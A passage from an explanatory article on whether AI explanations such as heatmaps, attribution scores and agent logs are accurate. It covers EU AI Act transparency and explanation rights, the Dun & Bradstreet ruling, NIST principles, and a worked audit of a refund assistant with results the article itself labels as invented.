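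*Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any technical features that help explain the output. They must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't require a similar figure for the explanations, so a provider might have to report how often a system is right, but not how often its heatmap highlights something the output didn't depend on. But the instructions must be correct, so a provider who presented an untested heatmap as the model's reasoning would take a legal risk.

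Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a model's recommendation, the bank has to explain how the recommendation affected the decision. A heatmap of the model's input can't show that, because it doesn't cover how the employee used the recommendation.

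None of the three articles mentions heatmaps or any other method of explanation, so the Act neither requires nor forbids them. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. That is a reasonable reading, but a heatmap can still be incorrect even if the technique that produced it generally helps with compliance.

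### When the rules apply

The EU postponed the dates with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* are 2 December 2027 for the fields listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law. These dates also apply to Article 13 because it is in the same section.

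Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone that chapter, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

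An assistant that only answers questions about refunds is probably not high-risk. The company must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since August 2026 according to the European Commission. This disclosure does not explain how the assistant arrived at "30 days".

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an article arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because this older right overshadows it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, is more hopeful about Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions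 effectively.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. This information was easy to understand, but a court in Vienna saw clear signs that it was false, because the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

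The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and a company must explain its system even if it is complex. For a credit profile, the judges said it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

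The Vienna court had also asked whether companies must disclose how much each input influenced the score, which is what attribution methods are meant to measure. The judges didn't include this in their answer. Attribution scores might still be part of an adequate explanation, but they can't replace the information the judges described about how different data would have affected the score.

Suppose an applicant's credit score starts at 60 and loses 12 points if she has recently moved, changed jobs or both. She has done both, so her score is 48, and the pass mark is 50. If the baseline is an applicant who has done neither, Shapley values give each event −6. Without the move, her score would still have been 48 because of the new job, but she could easily conclude from the Shapley values that she would have scored 54 and passed. The company can find out what her score would have been by changing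 the data and running the system again.

Secrecy can limit what the applicant sees, but it doesn't automatically cancel her right. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose. The authority or court could check a supplier's confidential test results in the same way if they were part of such a dispute. The ruling doesn't create a general right to audit language models.

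### Guidance and standards

The third principle in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is explanation accuracy. It means that an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. The first two principles are that a system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs and that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations. The fourth, knowledge limits, means that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

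NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. A clear heatmap might satisfy the first two of NIST's principles for explainable AI, that a system gives an explanation and that its users can understand it. The same heatmap could still fail the third, that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output, which is close to what researchers call faithfulness. The principles are voluntary and don't set a pass mark.

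ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes approaches to explainability and offers guidance on which suit the goals of different groups. It can help a company choose a method, but the company still has to test whether a heatmap is accurate for its own assistant.

Seth and Sankarapu think companies will struggle to show that they comply with the AI Act unless there are standard metrics for explanations. They think the current metrics aren't good enough, because studies use inconsistent measures, evaluators can manipulate the settings, and the methods don't suit large language models. They think these problems reinforce one another. They propose metrics that are harder to manipulate and separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance.

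Their case for standard metrics goes further than Article 13, which doesn't require anyone to measure explanations. Their criticism of the current metrics is more convincing. Random scores beat Integrated Gradients, an established method, in Huang and Chan's soft-masking test, so if the pass mark had been set between the two results, the random scores would have passed and Integrated Gradients would have failed.

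For now, a standard test procedure seems more realistic than a pass mark. It could require suppliers to remove the same number of words for every method, include random scores, and let someone else choose the examples. Auditors could then compare suppliers without treating one number as proof.

### What logs show

Logs matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as databases. Suppose the refund assistant becomes an agent that can approve refunds, and the company finds this log:

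| Step | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 1 | On 28 March, a customer asks to return a product |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order, which is dated 3 March |
| 3 | The agent fetches the returns policy, which allows 30 days |
| 4 | The agent calculates 2 April as the deadline |
| 5 | The agent refuses the refund because the deadline has passed |

The agent had the right information and calculated the right deadline, so the mistake happened after step 4. An auditor can see this from the log without a heatmap, but the log doesn't show why the agent refused. The model might have misjudged today's date, or followed a pattern from its training in which such requests usually came too late.

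A log can also rule out an explanation. If a complete log shows that the agent never received the policy, the answer can't have come from the copy in the company's database.

If the agent did receive the policy, the auditor can check whether it had any effect by rerunning the case with a changed policy. This requires the full prompt, the documents, the tool results, the settings and access to the same version of the model. Article 12 doesn't list these items, so a company could keep logs that satisfy the law but aren't detailed enough for this test.

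*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It includes a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and digital fingerprints that reveal whether someone has altered the evidence. Tool results are solid evidence of what the agent received, but a plan written by the model is weaker, for the same reasons as any other written reasoning. The survey doesn't test the packet in a working system.

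Technical logs can also leave out how people were involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the refund case, a log might show that an employee approved the refusal, but not whether she knew she was supposed to check the date.

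### Heatmap methods versus execution traces

An execution trace is a detailed log of an agent's steps. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared traces with attribution scores as ways to explain why agents fail. Their main experiment used 50 airline customer service tasks, which an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini tried to complete. Another model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded and checked it for six kinds of problem. Four of them show how mixed the results were:

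| Problem found in the trace | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions didn't fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Lost track of the situation | 53% | 19% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |

Losing track of the situation was the clearest warning sign. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this problem and 73.5% of runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues say it reduces the probability of success by 49%, which is a relative figure (the absolute difference is 36 percentage points). "Reduces" is too strong because it implies causation, and difficult tasks could cause both the confusion and the failure.

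The samples are small. The percentages in the table imply 19 failed and 31 successful runs, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. The clearest result therefore rests on 10 failed and 6 successful runs, and it was the strongest of six comparisons. In a second experiment with web tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool only in failed runs, but just 2 of its 33 runs succeeded.

For the attribution analysis, the team turned each airline run into six yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of problem. They trained a simple statistical model to predict success from these answers and used SHAP to measure how much each mattered. Fit with the goal ranked first, followed by keeping track of the situation and correct tool use. The team concluded that attribution can summarise which problems tend to accompany failure across many runs, but can't reliably show what went wrong in a particular run.

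The comparison was unequal because SHAP explained the small statistical model, not o4-mini, and received only six answers per run, while GPT-5 could read the whole trace. The experiment did not test whether a heatmap of o4-mini's prompt could show which tool result led to a bad decision. The team also did not check GPT-5's findings against mistakes that people had located. The team acknowledges that the AI judge is subjective and that the findings are mostly correlations.

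Even so, traces are probably the better place to start. An auditor can see in the log that the agent refused a refund before the deadline, and then investigate that step with a heatmap or a changed prompt.

### An audit of the refund assistant

Suppose the supplier claims that the assistant answers refund questions from the returns policy. As evidence, the supplier offers a heatmap of one answer, with the policy in the strongest colour, and a score of 0.62. That score comes from suppressing the policy and the handbook together, and suppressing the policy alone gave only 0.02. The 0.62 therefore supports a claim about the two documents together, and only for that one answer.

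The auditor chooses 100 real customer questions and changes the refund period in one document or both, including in headings and summaries. She uses 14 days because an unbelievable period could make the model fall back on memory, as in Abbas and colleagues' test. The results (invented) are:

| Policy | Handbook | Answers "30" | Answers "14" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 98 | 0 | 2 |
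| 14 days | 14 days | 11 | 86 | 3 |
| 14 days | 30 days | 58 | 35 | 7 |
| 30 days | 14 days | 38 | 55 | 7 |

When both documents say 14 days, 86 answers match them. The 11 that stay at 30 probably come from training, and nobody outside the supplier can trace them further without the training data. If the questions are a random sample, the true rate of such answers is probably between about 6% and 19%.

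The bottom row is the most revealing because the assistant follows the handbook in 55 cases, even though the policy says 30 days and the model may remember 30 days from training. The row above is harder to interpret because an answer of "30" could come from either the handbook or memory. The supplier's claim about the policy is therefore misleading, at least when the documents disagree. When they agree, the test can't separate their effects.

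The auditor needs only the ability to edit the documents and ask questions, so she can do all this without the supplier's help. Checking the heatmaps takes more access. For each of the 100 questions, the supplier removes the highlighted sentences, then removes the same number of random sentences from the documents and compares the effects. The audit report should contain at least the following:

| What to report | Entry for the refund assistant |
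|---|---|
| Output explained | Log-probability of "30", with the preceding words of the answer held fixed |
| Method | Suppressing the documents together and separately |
| Baseline | The same prompt without the two documents |
| Comparison with random | The highlighted sentences had the larger effect for 88 of 100 questions |
| Failures | The other 12 questions, and the 11 answers that stayed at "30" when both documents said 14 |
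| Conditions | Model version, settings, date, number of runs and who chose the questions |

The supplier could cite the 86 out of 100 as evidence that the assistant usually takes the refund period from the company's documents. The company also learns that correcting the policy alone won't be enough, because many customers will probably still get the wrong answer as long as the handbook contains an old refund period.
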